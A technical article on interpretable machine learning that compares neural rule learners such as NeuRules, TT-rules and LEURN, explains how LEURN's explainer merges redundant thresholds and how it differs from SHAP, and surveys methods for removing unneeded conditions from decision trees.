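NeuRules combines the conditions of a rule using a weighted harmonic mean, an average that falls to zero if any condition with a positive weight is zero. On its own, this would stop learning, because one false condition would also reduce the gradients to zero, and training could never remove it. Xu and colleagues therefore add a small slack that keeps the gradients alive. Training then lowers the weights of conditions that are often false where the rule should apply, and a condition whose weight reaches zero drops out. Without the slack, the average F1 score fell by about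 a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. (F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are right with the share of actual positives found.)

The model also learns the order of the list. Each rule has a priority. Early in training, the prediction combines several matching rules, with most of the weight on the highest-priority rule. By the end, that rule has almost all of the weight. Fixing the order in advance lowered the average F1 by 0.05, and so did using equally spaced thresholds instead of learned ones.

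With a limit of ten rules, NeuRules had an average F1 of 0.79 on 22 two-class datasets, against 0.77 for the next best method, an earlier neural rule list called RL-Net. Half of its rules had four conditions or fewer, but some very long ones raised the average to nearly eight. Xu and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.88 on six datasets with more than two classes, but the six individual scores average 0.83. The reported average seems to leave out Yeast, the hardest dataset. NeuRules still ranks first when Yeast is included.

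### An outside comparison

NeuRules did much worse when Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, tested it on 42 datasets. They gave all methods the same tuning budget and measured macro-F1, which counts every class equally:

| Model | Type | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 78.78 |
| FLARE | weighted fuzzy rules | 77.67 |
| GRANDE | many trees trained by gradient descent | 76.17 |
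| CART | single standard tree | 73.48 |
| RRL | neural rule learner | 69.99 |
| NeuRules | neural rule list | 65.83 |
| GradTree | single tree trained by gradient descent | 62.16 |

The researchers who ran this comparison also developed FLARE, so they had an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't explain why CART, a decades-old algorithm, beat NeuRules by almost eight points. Xu and colleagues had compared NeuRules only with other rule learners, mostly on two-class data and with a strict limit on the number of rules. Their results support using NeuRules to learn very short rule lists, but not to replace ordinary trees.

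Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also investigated why neural rule learners fall behind. They kept the rules that RRL had found and refitted only the weights that combine them into a prediction, which raised its score by 4.35 points. They then built 30 completely random trees and fitted only the weights of their leaves. This scored 72.24, higher than any of the four published learners they examined in this way, so good weights can make up for random rules.

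The finding may help explain LEURN's results, since LEURN also adds up weighted contributions from many tests, whereas NeuRules relies on a single matching rule. The comparison didn't include LEURN, so this is a guess. If it is right, the design that helps LEURN's results also makes its predictions harder to understand, because readers have to add up many contributions instead of finding the one rule that applies.

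FLARE shows that such a sum does not have to be enormous. A small version scored 74.00 with an average of 33 rules, most of which had a single condition. However, its conditions are fuzzy (someone can be "young" to a degree of 0.92), so these are not strictly threshold rules. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did not test how well people understood the rules.

### TT-rules

Another way to get exact rules is to keep each part of the network small enough to test on every possible input. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) does this with a network called TT-rules. The network first turns each numerical feature into yes-or-no answers using learned thresholds, such as "more than 11 years of education". Small blocks of neurons then combine these answers. A block's weights can be any numbers, but it has at most nine yes-or-no inputs and one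 yes-or-no output. Nine inputs have only 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so a program can run the block on all of them, record the results in a truth table and convert it into an equivalent rule. A final weighted sum combines the rules.

On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the large version of TT-rules had an AUC of 0.906. XGBoost had 0.913, an ordinary deep network 0.902 and a decision tree 0.872. The rules could be printed, unlike LEURN's tree, but 288 remained after shortening. A smaller version had 130 rules and lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

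Benamira and colleagues shorten the rules in two ways. The first removes conditions that are unnecessary because some combinations of features can't occur. For example, nobody is born in both the US and the UK, so a rule that requires a UK birthplace doesn't also need to exclude a US one. This doesn't change the prediction for any person who could exist. The second removes a block if its truth table is nearly the same as another's, or nearly the opposite, and uses the other block's output instead. This can change some predictions because the match may not be exact. On Adult, the two steps together reduced the total size of the rules by about a quarter and lowered the accuracy from 0.846 to 0.842.

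## How LEURN's explainer removes redundant thresholds and merges their contributions

LEURN tests every feature once per layer, so a network with 14 features and ten layers runs 140 tests on each input. Describing the cell, or region, that contains the input takes at most two limits per feature, or 28 in all. The other thresholds are redundant. Aytekin's explainer, a program that prints the reasons for a single prediction, removes them from the list and merges their contributions so that the total stays the same.

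In LEURN, every test contributes to the score, even a redundant test with only one possible answer. If we delete a redundant test, we have to add its contribution somewhere else to keep the score the same. An ordinary decision tree doesn't need this step because only its leaves hold values.

### The procedure

Aytekin describes the procedure in one paragraph. For a network with one threshold per feature in each layer (k = 2), we can write it as six steps:

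1. Run the input through the network and record each test's threshold, answer and contribution.
2. Give every feature a lower limit of minus infinity and an upper limit of plus infinity.
3. Go through the layers in order. If a threshold lies strictly between its feature's two limits, keep it. Depending on the answer, it becomes the new lower or upper limit.
4. If a threshold lies on or outside one of the limits, it is redundant. Delete it and add its contribution to that of the earlier threshold that set the limit.
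5. Bypass the calculation that produced the deleted threshold.
6. Divide the biases equally among the rules.

Steps 2 and 3 are the interval check from the first section. Step 4 also requires the program to record which threshold set each limit.

To illustrate LEURN's explanations, Aytekin imagines a model that decides how much to invest in a company, based partly on its price/earnings ratio (the share price divided by yearly earnings per share). The version below is simpler but has a redundant threshold. The company's ratio is 17.

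| Layer | Result of the test | Limits before the test | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ratio below 20 | none | +$1,000 |
| Second | ratio below 25 | below 20 | +$200 |
| Third | ratio above 15 | below 20 | −$500 |

The model invests $700. The second threshold is redundant because a ratio below 20 is also below 25, so the explainer adds its $200 to "below 20", the test that makes it redundant. The explanation now has two lines, "below 20: +$1,200" and "above 15: −$500", which still add up to $700. If we had deleted the second test and its $200, the explanation would have accounted for only $500.

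### Why the output stays the same

Before the final activation, LEURN's score is a sum over all the tests on the path:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ + β

Here e is a test's embedding, w is its weight in the last layer, and β is the bias. Each embedding is the test's answer (1 or −1) multiplied by tanh(τ), where τ sets the threshold.

Let r be a redundant test and p the earlier test that set the limit. All inputs that reach r on this branch have given the same answers so far. Since thresholds depend only on earlier answers, τ is the same for all of these inputs. Their answer to r is also the same, because the limit forces it. So the contribution of r is a constant, C, and we can move it:

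wₚeₚ + C + (other terms) = (wₚeₚ + C) + (other terms)

The left side is the network's sum and the right side is the explainer's. The final activation receives the same number either way.

The embedding of r also helps set the thresholds in later layers. These thresholds are weighted sums too, so the same regrouping works. We add r's contribution to each later threshold to p's, which leaves the threshold unchanged. Deleting r without this step could move a later threshold and change the model's output for some inputs.

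The argument extends from one path to the whole tree. With k = 2, the first layer has one threshold per feature, so none of its tests is redundant. The answers to these tests determine the second layer's thresholds. Those thresholds, together with the limits, determine which second-layer tests are redundant and what the redundant tests' answers must be. The informative answers in the first two layers therefore determine the third layer's thresholds, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. A tree that contains only the informative tests gives every input the same score as the network.

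The later version of the code, which Aytekin published on Hugging Face, uses this to generate new inputs. It goes through the layers and picks a random answer for each test on a numerical feature, unless the threshold lies outside the current limits. In that case only one answer is possible, and the program uses it.

The proof has two practical limits. Computers round the result of each addition, so regrouping can change the last digits of a score, which could change the predicted class of an input almost exactly on the border between two classes. The bypass in step 5 also saves computation only on branches already examined. In the third layer of a network with 14 features, each threshold is a weighted sum of 28 embeddings plus a bias. Once we know that a threshold is redundant on a branch, we can store a constant in place of that sum. But on an unexplored branch, the network has to compute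 the threshold before anyone can tell that it is redundant.

The procedure is also less clear for networks with more than two steps. With k = 10, a feature has nine thresholds per layer but only one embedding, so the individual thresholds have no contributions of their own to move. The embedding is constant only if all nine thresholds lie outside the limits, and Aytekin doesn't discuss cases where only some of them do. The later code always uses two steps, so the problem doesn't arise there.

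### Superseded thresholds

Suppose the investment model has a fourth test, which finds that the ratio is below 18 and adds $100. The threshold of 20 was informative earlier, but it is now redundant because any ratio below 18 is also below 20. We can drop it from the explanation and add its $1,200 to the contribution of the tighter threshold. The explanation then has +$1,300 for a ratio below 18 and −$500 for a ratio above 15, or $800 in total. This is exact for any company with a ratio between 15 and 18, since all such companies give the same answers to the tests. The test at 20 still has to stay in the tree.

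Aytekin's description of the procedure covers only redundant thresholds. However, a worked example in the same paper shows that the explainer merges superseded ones as well. The example uses the Half Moon dataset, with one crescent coloured blue and the other orange. The network has two inputs, x and y, and the explanation concerns one orange point:

| Layer | Result for x | Result for y |
|---|---|---|
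| First | below 1.018 | below 0.498 |
| Second | below 0.181 | below −0.490 |
| Third | above −0.998 | none listed |

LEURN tests both features in every layer, so the third layer must also have had a threshold for y, presumably a redundant one. After the second layer, the point's region still contained a few blue points, which the third threshold for x excluded.

The final part of the explanation lists three contributions to the score for orange. "x below 0.181" lowers the score, while "y below −0.490" and "x above −0.998" raise it. The two first-layer thresholds are not listed because tighter ones replaced them.

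In Aytekin's example, the explainer says that "x below 0.181" contributes −0.009 to the third threshold and "y below −0.490" contributes −0.989. These add up to −0.998, which is the whole threshold, even though four earlier tests and a bias went into it. The explainer must therefore have merged the bias and the contributions of the redundant first-layer thresholds into those of the two tighter ones.

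The example also shows how LEURN's features interact. Almost all of the number that sets the last threshold on x is credited to the answers about y.

Aytekin explains the signs of the three contributions by looking at a plot of the data. For example, most points with x below 0.181 are blue, so it makes sense that this result counts against orange. Aytekin acknowledges as a limitation that the method doesn't show why "y below −0.490" should raise the score, so people have to interpret the rules and their contributions, or speculate about them. Aytekin thinks LEURN is best used to assist an expert in the field, who can check whether each explanation makes sense.

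Aytekin's later code merges more. It keeps the tightest limit on each side and adds up all the contributions from a feature, whichever side they came from. For the original three-test company, it would print "ratio 15 to 20: +$700". That is shorter, but it doesn't show that a ratio above 15 counted against the company.

The code represents each category, such as an occupation, as a short list of learned numbers and tests those numbers against thresholds. The explainer prints every category whose numbers all lie within the limits, joined by "OR", without showing the numbers. Aytekin also dropped the multiplication by tanh(τ), so a test now contributes plus or minus a fixed weight, whatever its threshold. The proof still holds because a redundant test still has only one possible result.

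### A census record and limits that exclude nobody

The second worked example comes from the Adult dataset of US census records. Aytekin prints the explanation for a married man with a bachelor's degree and an executive job in state government. The 14 contributions add up to 1.054, which the sigmoid function turns into a 74% probability that he earns more than $50,000.

The table below sets the limits for the six numerical features beside the ranges that *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) gives for the data:

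| Feature | Limits in the explanation | Range in the data | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 66.79 to 71.75 | 17 to 90 | +0.123 |
| Education number | 12.83 to 13.13 | 1 to 16 | +0.201 |
| Hours worked per week | 39.91 to 40.52 | 1 to 99 | −0.034 |
| Capital loss | −10,163 to 238 | 0 to 4,356 | −0.061 |
| Capital gain | −1,413,678 to 7,433,545 | 0 to 99,999 | −0.088 |
| Final weight | −612,719,168 to 14,254,151 | 13,492 to 1,490,400 | −0.003 |

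The first three features take whole-number values, so their limits simplify to an age between 67 and 71, an education number of 13, and exactly 40 hours of work a week. The explanation is therefore exact for a very small group of people, who must also match the man on eight categories such as occupation and marital status.

The limits on the last two features, capital gain and final weight (a statistical weight that comes with each census record), exclude nobody in the data. The upper limit on capital gain is about 74 times the largest gain in the dataset, and the upper limit on the final weight is almost ten times the largest weight. Aytekin calls these rules redundant, but the explainer can't remove them with the interval check because no earlier test makes them redundant, and they look redundant only to someone who knows the range of the data.

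We could remove them by starting each feature's limits at the edges of that range instead of at infinity. The rewriting would then be exact only for inputs in that range. A person with a capital gain of $8 million would lie outside this man's cell in the original network, but the shortened explanation would place that person inside it. Starting the lower limit at zero would be safer if the census never records a negative gain.

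There would also be no earlier threshold to receive the deleted rule's contribution. Aytekin suggests treating such contributions as a bias of the cell, which seems right. The explanation assigns −0.088 to capital gain, but changing only this man's gain to any other amount from $0 to $99,999 would leave all of his answers and his score the same. The −0.088 is part of the constant for his cell and doesn't measure the effect of capital gains on his score.

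The reason the thresholds ended up so far out is less clear. The upper limit on the final weight is about 133 standard deviations above the mean, calculated from the mean and standard deviation in YData's *census report* (2025), a statistical profile of the dataset. Batch normalisation could be responsible. If training shrinks a feature's learned scale almost to zero, converting its thresholds back to original units means dividing by that tiny scale, which pushes them far beyond the data. The network would then be ignoring the feature, at least for people like this man. Ignoring the final weight would be sensible, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* also leaves it out, following earlier studies. Ignoring capital gain would make less sense, since people with large gains tend to be well off.

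Aytekin finds a different problem with capital loss, whose contribution is negative even though the man's limits point to no loss. Aytekin thinks this decision may not make sense, but sees an advantage in people being able to spot such decisions when they monitor the model. The negative sign may be reasonable, though. People who report capital losses must own investments, so reporting none could be a mild sign of a lower income. Or the contribution may be little more than another constant, since YData reports that 95.3% of the people in the training file have a capital loss of zero. We can't determine which reading is right from the explanation alone.

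### The total is exact, but the split is a choice

The proof shows that the contributions add up to the network's score, but other ways of dividing the score among the rules may also be correct. Several parts of the procedure are conventions.

One of them is the equal division of the bias. Suppose the investment model also adds a constant $60 to every investment. If we divide it among the original three tests and then merge, the two remaining rules get $1,240 and −$480. If we merge first, they get $1,230 and −$470. The total is $760 either way. Aytekin's description divides the bias last, whereas the later code divides it before adding anything up. Aytekin's code also gives an equal share to each number that enters the network, so a category encoded as five numbers gets five times as much of the bias as age does.

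This matters most for small contributions. In the census example, working for state government contributes +0.013 and being white +0.012. Aytekin describes both as positive factors, but doesn't report the size of the bias. If each feature's share of the bias was more than 0.013, both contributions would be negative without that share.

Another convention adds a redundant threshold's contribution to that of the threshold that makes it redundant. In the small loan network from the previous section, the first layer tests whether age is above 45 and income is above 36 (in thousands). Passing the income test contributes +0.20 for everyone. For applicants over 45 who pass it, the next income threshold is 34.7, which is redundant because their income is already known to be above 36. It contributes +0.26, so the explanation shows "income above 36: +0.46". For younger applicants, the next income threshold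 is 53.2, which is informative, so its contribution isn't merged. A 40-year-old who earns 45 therefore sees "income above 36: +0.20".

The same rule has two different values, depending on age. We could just as well credit the extra 0.26 to the age test, because its result helped set the income threshold at 34.7. Crediting income keeps each amount with the feature that was tested, which makes the explanation easier to follow. But +0.46 isn't the fixed value of having an income above 36.

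Features that repeat each other cause a similar problem. The Adult dataset records education twice, as a name and as a number. YData counts 5,355 people with a bachelor's degree and 5,355 with education number 13. In the man's explanation, the name contributes +0.190 and the number +0.201. Aytekin regards the similar values as a sign of consistency, and names the man's executive job, at +0.297, as the largest positive factor. Together, the two education entries contribute +0.390, which would make education the largest.

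### Influence through later thresholds

One experiment provides some evidence that the contributions identify useful features. Aytekin added ten random features to the Half Moon data and summed each feature's contributions over the training set. By this measure, the two real features were each at least 4.34 times as important as any random one. But this is an easy test because the random features were unrelated to the labels.

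A harder problem is that a feature can affect the score in two ways. Its tests contribute to the final sum, and their answers also move the thresholds for other features. The contributions to the score include only the first effect. LEURN's explainer can print the second separately, as it did for the −0.989 in the Half Moon example. But that number is a share of a threshold on x, so we can't add it to a share of the score.

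The loan network shows that this can reverse the apparent effect of a feature. Here are the results for a 52-year-old at three different incomes:

| Income | Contribution of age | Contribution of income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.27 | −0.78 | 0.49 |
| 30 | +1.27 | +0.38 | 1.65 |
| 60 | +1.08 | +0.46 | 1.54 |

When income rises from 30 to 60, income's contribution goes up but the score goes down. The higher income changes the result of the first income test, which moves the second age threshold from 51.2 to 47.3. The applicant passes the age test either way, but passing it at the lower threshold contributes less. An applicant who saw only the contributions for an income of 60 would conclude that income helped by 0.46, and might not realize that an income of 30 would have given a better score.

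### The disagreement with SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method that gives each feature an importance value for one prediction. SHAP starts from the model's score for a reference, which can be one input or the average of many. It then replaces the reference's values with those of the input being explained, one feature at a time, and records how much the score changes. A feature's SHAP value is its average change over all possible orders of replacement. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing a prediction into a sum of feature effects has a certain set of desirable properties.

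Aytekin applied SHAP to the trained LEURN network and compared the results for the man in the census example:

| Feature | LEURN's contribution | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Native country: USA | +0.119 | −0.995 |
| Age: 67 to 71 | +0.123 | +0.979 |
| Marital status: married | +0.172 | +0.764 |
| Occupation: executive | +0.297 | +0.180 |
| Education: bachelor's degree | +0.190 | −0.251 |
| Education number: 13 | +0.201 | +0.578 |
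| Employer: state government | +0.013 | −0.203 |
| Race: white | +0.012 | −0.098 |
| Six other features together | −0.072 | +0.102 |
| Total | 1.054 | 1.055 |

Aytekin argues that LEURN's contributions are exact, so SHAP's values should have been similar. SHAP gives being from the US one of the largest negative contributions, which Aytekin considers wrong because "in reality" its contribution is positive. Aytekin also thinks it makes no sense that SHAP ranks being married above having an executive job, and reports similar differences across the dataset.

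The argument wrongly assumes that both methods measure the same quantity. LEURN's figure for a feature is what its tests add to the final sum. SHAP measures how the score changes compared with a reference, which includes the effect of any change in the thresholds for other features. The two methods can therefore give different but correct figures for the income of the 52-year-old who earns 60. LEURN's figure is +0.46. SHAP's would be −0.11 if its reference were the same person with an income of 30, because the score falls from 1.65 at an income of 30 to 1.54 at 60.

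The two methods can disagree even when features don't interact. If being from the US adds 0.12 to the score and the reference's country adds 1.11, SHAP gives the US the difference, −0.99. SHAP's values therefore depend heavily on the reference, and Aytekin doesn't say which one the comparison used.

SHAP may have compared this man with an unusual reference. SHAP values add up to the person's score minus the reference's score. Here they add up to almost exactly the man's score, so the reference must have scored about zero, which means a 50% chance of earning more than $50,000. Only about a quarter of the people in the dataset earn that much, so an average over typical people would probably have scored well below zero. The large negative value for native country also suggests an unusual reference. Most people in the data are from the US, so replacing this man's country with that of a typical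 person would usually change nothing, and the average effect should be small. If the reference was unusual, the value for native country is due more to the reference than to the man being from the US.

Some of the disagreement between LEURN and SHAP also disappears when we combine the two education features, which carry the same information. Their combined contribution is +0.390 in LEURN and +0.327 in SHAP. These totals are similar, but the two methods divide them differently between the features.

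None of this proves that the SHAP values are accurate, since programs often estimate them from a sample of replacements. A more direct check would be to change only the man's country and run the network again.

The later code can do this for every feature. Deepcause advertises the addition as a way to discover "average causal effects", but the effects are on the model's output, and changing someone's recorded country doesn't change what they earn. For each feature, Aytekin's program tries one value from every other cell the input could reach by changing that feature, then averages the differences in score. The 52-year-old who earns 60 could reach two other cells by changing income. Their score is 0.11 lower than it would be with an income of 30 and 1.05 higher than with an income of 20, so the program would report an average effect of +0.47.

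This average includes the influence that the contributions leave out, but it depends on another convention, which is that every cell counts equally, whether it contains thousands of people or none. The program also searches numerical features from −100 to 100, although the code expects real data to lie between about −1 and 1, so some cells in the average may contain only impossible values.

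## Unneeded conditions in ordinary decision trees

Suppose a lender decides on loans with this tree (amounts in thousands):

- If income is above 50, approve.
- Otherwise, test whether savings are above 20.
  - If they are, approve.
  - If they aren't, reject.

The middle leaf gives the rule "if income is at most 50 and savings are above 20, approve". The income condition is unneeded. For example, an applicant with savings of 30 gets the loan with an income of 40, and would still get it through the first leaf with an income of 60. We can shorten the rule to "if savings are above 20, approve", and it will still match the tree's decision for every applicant it covers.

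The interval check can't find this condition because it only compares thresholds on the same feature, and savings above 20 imply nothing about income. The condition is unneeded because applicants with an income above 50 also get the loan. If the lender rejected them all, the condition would have to stay. The income test must still stay in the tree, because without it an applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 10 would be rejected.

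The condition is in the rule because the tree happens to test income first. A tree that tested savings first would approve the same applicants, but its middle rule would be "savings at most 20 and income above 50", where the savings condition is unneeded. Siala and colleagues call this "global redundancy", to distinguish it from local redundancy, where the rest of a rule implies one of its conditions.

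### Dropping one feature at a time

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) give fast methods for finding unneeded conditions. They worry that in medicine, for example, such conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

Their central concept is the abductive path explanation. Take a path that predicts class c, and let Sᵢ be the values of feature i that the path allows. A set E of features on the path is an abductive path explanation if

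every input with xᵢ in Sᵢ for all i in E has class c

and if removing any feature from E would break this guarantee. The explanation holds for everyone on the path. For the applicant with savings of 30, it is "savings above 20", which is more informative than "savings of exactly 30".

One of their algorithms finds such a set by repeatedly searching the tree:

1. Start with all the features that the path tests. Features that it doesn't test are free, meaning that they may take any value.
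2. Pick one of the path's features and make it free too.
3. Go down the tree from the root. At a test on a free feature, follow every branch. At a test on any other feature, follow only the branches that the path's conditions allow.
4. If the search reaches a leaf with a different class, restore the feature's conditions. Otherwise, leave the feature free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the path's other features. Those that are not free at the end form the explanation.

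On the loan tree, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Path | Feature made free | Can the search reach another class? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| income at most 50, savings above 20: approve | income | no, both branches lead to approval | drop income |
| | savings (income is already free) | yes, low income and low savings lead to rejection | keep savings |
| income at most 50, savings at most 20: reject | income | yes, an income above 50 leads to approval | keep income |
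| | savings | yes, savings above 20 lead to approval | keep savings |

The rejection rule needs both conditions because passing either test is enough for approval.

One pass through the features is enough. Making more features free can only make more branches reachable, so a feature we had to restore earlier can't become unneeded later. Each feature requires at most one search of the tree, so the running time is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features.

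We can also find the explanation by comparing the path with every leaf of another class. The loan tree's only rejecting leaf contradicts the approval path on savings alone, so we must keep savings but not income. When there are several such leaves, each one must contradict the path on at least one feature we keep. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives an example with four yes-or-no features. The tree predicts 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ and x₄ are both 1. One path is "x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1". The four leaves that predict 0 contradict it on x₁ or x₃, on x₁ or x₄, on x₃ alone and on x₄ alone. Keeping x₃ and x₄ excludes all four, so the conditions on x₁ and x₂ are unneeded.

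The explanation we get can depend on the order in which we try the features, so it may not be the shortest. In a tree trained on the coil2000 dataset, one path of length 10 had 39 different explanations, each with two to four features. Finding the shortest explanation is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly for every tree.

The algorithm also keeps or drops all the conditions on a feature together. In a tree that predicts reoffending, one shortened rule requires an age of at most 25 and two or three prior offences. Izza and colleagues note that two or more would be enough, but they leave widening conditions this way to future work. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) covers explanations that do widen conditions. In its example, being at least 55 and having blood type A is enough for a decision, and the more general explanation also includes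 blood type B, which would have led to the same decision.

### Why a smaller tree doesn't solve the problem

Even a well-built tree can have unneeded conditions. Izza and colleagues prove this with a function of m yes-or-no features that returns 1 if at least one feature is 1. Whichever feature a tree tests first, a 1 means the function returns 1, and a 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. Every tree that computes the function exactly, without useless tests, therefore has a path with m − 1 zeros followed by a 1, and only that 1 is needed. The loan tree is the case with two features. If a lender accepted any of ten grounds for a loan, the longest approval path would have ten conditions, nine of them unneeded.

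The same happens when a lender requires both a high income and high savings. A tree that tests income first contains the rule "if income is above 50 and savings are at most 20, reject", which doesn't need its income condition.

Some trees have no unneeded conditions. For example, the lender's tree might first check whether applicants are employed, then test savings for those who are and business turnover for those who aren't. Every condition is needed because the first answer determines which of the other two features matters. Izza and colleagues prove that a tree has no unneeded conditions only if its paths form a minimal set of rules for each class, with no overlap between rules. They argue that such trees are very unlikely in practice, but their proof doesn't include an estimate of how unlikely.

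### How often it happens

To find out, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets. They used two programs: the optimal tree classifier from the company Interpretable AI, limited to a depth of six, and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), which often grew much deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had at least one unneeded feature. (The 2020 paper reports exactly the same averages for 80 datasets, so the authors may have carried them over without recalculating them.)

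The results varied widely between datasets, as these examples from the 2020 paper show:

| Dataset | Program | Paths | Paths with unneeded features | Average share of features unneeded on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Interpretable AI | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| Adult | ITI | 255 | 75% | 22% |
| Car | Interpretable AI | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| Car | ITI | 29 | 65% | 30% |
| Lending | Interpretable AI | 23 | 73% | 25% |
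| Lending | ITI | 254 | 69% | 25% |
| Letter | Interpretable AI | 64 | 1% | 20% |
| Letter | ITI | 2,429 | 6% | 9% |

In a shallow tree, an affected path often loses just one or two conditions. In the Adult tree from Interpretable AI, for instance, a third of the paths lose about a quarter of their features, and the rest lose none.

Removing unneeded conditions seems to shorten paths far more in deep trees. A path of length 40 in an ITI tree for thyroid data had explanations with only five or six features. But these path lengths appear to include repeated tests on the same feature, since one path in the Adult tree has length 16 and the 2020 paper lists only 12 features for that dataset. Part of the reduction therefore comes from counting all the thresholds on a feature as one condition.

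Izza and colleagues also examined published trees from programs that search for an optimal tree. Two of these, OSDT and GOSDT, look for the best balance between accuracy and a small number of leaves. Their trees had only five to nine paths, but between 55% and 75% of them contained unneeded features. On one dataset, the share was 55% for GOSDT and 62% for CART, which doesn't search for an optimal tree.

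An OSDT tree that classifies tic-tac-toe positions has a path with five conditions: X holds the bottom-right and top-right squares, but not the centre, top-left or bottom-left. The two squares that X holds are enough to guarantee the class, so the other three conditions (60%) are unneeded.

Izza and colleagues list 24 decision trees that authors chose as simple illustrations in textbooks, surveys and research papers. Every tree has at least one path with an unneeded feature. The list isn't exhaustive, so it doesn't prove that every textbook tree has the problem.

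Finding and removing the unneeded features took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the Interpretable AI trees, compared with 70 seconds for training. For the ITI trees, it took an average of 0.29 seconds, longer than the 0.1 seconds needed to train a tree but still short enough for everyday use.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if being interpretable means giving short explanations. Their experiments support this, but they measured only length and did not test whether people understood the shortened rules better.

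### Rewriting the whole tree

In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) rewrite the whole tree as a minimal list of rules for each class, instead of shortening one path at a time. The loan tree becomes "approve if income is above 50 or savings are above 20" and "reject if neither is true". These rules don't depend on the order of the tests, so the tree that starts with savings gives the same rules.

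This helps identify trees that look different but make identical predictions. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison, McTavish and colleagues collected all the small trees that were nearly as good as the best one. On average, there were 12,785 trees but only 2,135 distinct sets of predictions.

Shorter rules also help when data are missing. If an applicant has savings of 30 but hasn't stated an income, we can't get past the first test in the loan tree, yet the savings rule already guarantees approval. McTavish and colleagues deleted half of the feature values at random from four datasets. Their method classified 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the tree from the root. It gives an answer exactly when every possible value of the missing features would lead to the same class, so we don't have to guess those values.

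The weakness of this approach is its running time. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) constructed trees for which the number of possible explanations doubles with every six extra nodes. The rewriting method took 46 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes, and they stopped it after almost 42 hours on one with 45. An algorithm that drops one condition at a time found a single explanation in 1.7 seconds on a tree with 1,203 nodes, and in under four minutes on one with 6,003. They also show that we can handle missing values and compare two trees without rewriting the trees.

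These trees were designed to be difficult. The problem didn't arise in McTavish and colleagues' main experiments because their trees had a depth of at most three, and therefore at most seven tests. For large trees, shortening individual paths is the safer choice.

Missing data can also leave a case with no explanation. If we know only that an applicant's income is 40, the loan tree may approve or reject the application, depending on savings. *ReasonX* (2026) argues that explanations of this kind therefore don't extend easily to incomplete cases. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's algorithm accepts incomplete cases, but only if the known values determine the class.

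Other recent work changes how programs search for explanations or what the explanations guarantee. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses a general logic solver for the search. The solver chooses conditions to drop and rejects any choice that makes both classes reachable, the same check that Izza and colleagues' algorithm uses.

Allowing a few exceptions makes the task harder, because adding a true condition can then make approval less likely. Suppose half of all applicants have an income above 50, half have savings above 20, and the two are unrelated. The lender then approves 75% of applicants overall, but only 50% of those with an income of at most 50. A strict guarantee still holds when true conditions are added.

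This breaks the one-pass method. Suppose we want an explanation of the approval path that is right for at least 70% of the applicants it covers. If we drop the savings condition first, we are left with "income at most 50", which is right only 50% of the time, so we restore the savings condition. We then drop income and stop at "savings above 20". But we could have dropped both conditions, since 75% of all applicants get a loan. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) states that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find minimal explanations of this kind for individual predictions of decision trees, even when the features are independent. A polynomial-time algorithm can find one set of features that meets the target on average over all inputs.

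### Overlapping rules and lost scores

Each applicant follows exactly one path through the original tree, but the shortened rules can overlap. Someone with an income of 60 and savings of 30 meets both approval rules. Overlapping rules always give the same class, because each rule covers only applicants whom the tree puts in that rule's class. But we can no longer add the rules' shares to get the total approved. If 40% of applicants meet the income rule and 30% meet the savings rule, the lender may approve anywhere from 40% to 70% of them.

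The shortened rules also no longer form a tree, so a program has to store them separately or compute them when someone asks for an explanation. In *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, Huang and Marques-Silva consider devices with too little time or power to run an explanation algorithm. A ready-made set of rules is more practical for these devices.

A more serious limitation is that the method preserves only the predicted class. Suppose the loan tree also estimates the chance of repayment, with 95% at the first leaf and 85% at the second. The rule "savings above 20" covers applicants from both leaves, so it guarantees approval but not a particular estimate. The 2020 paper includes a real example, a small tree that predicts whether the weather is suitable for tennis. The condition "overcast" alone guarantees a yes, but it covers days from two leaves, one with 83.3% confidence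 and the other apparently with 100%.

LEURN's explainer avoids this loss by merging contributions, but an ordinary tree has no contributions to merge. We could preserve the score by treating each different value as a separate class. But if every leaf has its own value, we can't drop any feature on an applicant's path, because changing that feature's value can reverse one of its tests and send the applicant to a leaf with a different score.

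## Forests and boosted trees made smaller with identical predictions

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of dozens or hundreds of trees, so unlike a single tree, it has contributions that can be merged. A random forest trains each tree on a random variation of the data and takes a vote among them. Boosting trains trees one after another, each focusing on the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their weighted outputs. The trees in both kinds of ensemble partly repeat each other, and we can often remove much of this repetition without changing any prediction.

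### Adding up one-split trees

Boosting often uses trees with a single split, known as stumps. Suppose three stumps test the same feature x:

- The first adds 0.4 if x is above 2.
- The second adds −0.1 if x is above 2.
- The third adds 0.3 if x is above 5.

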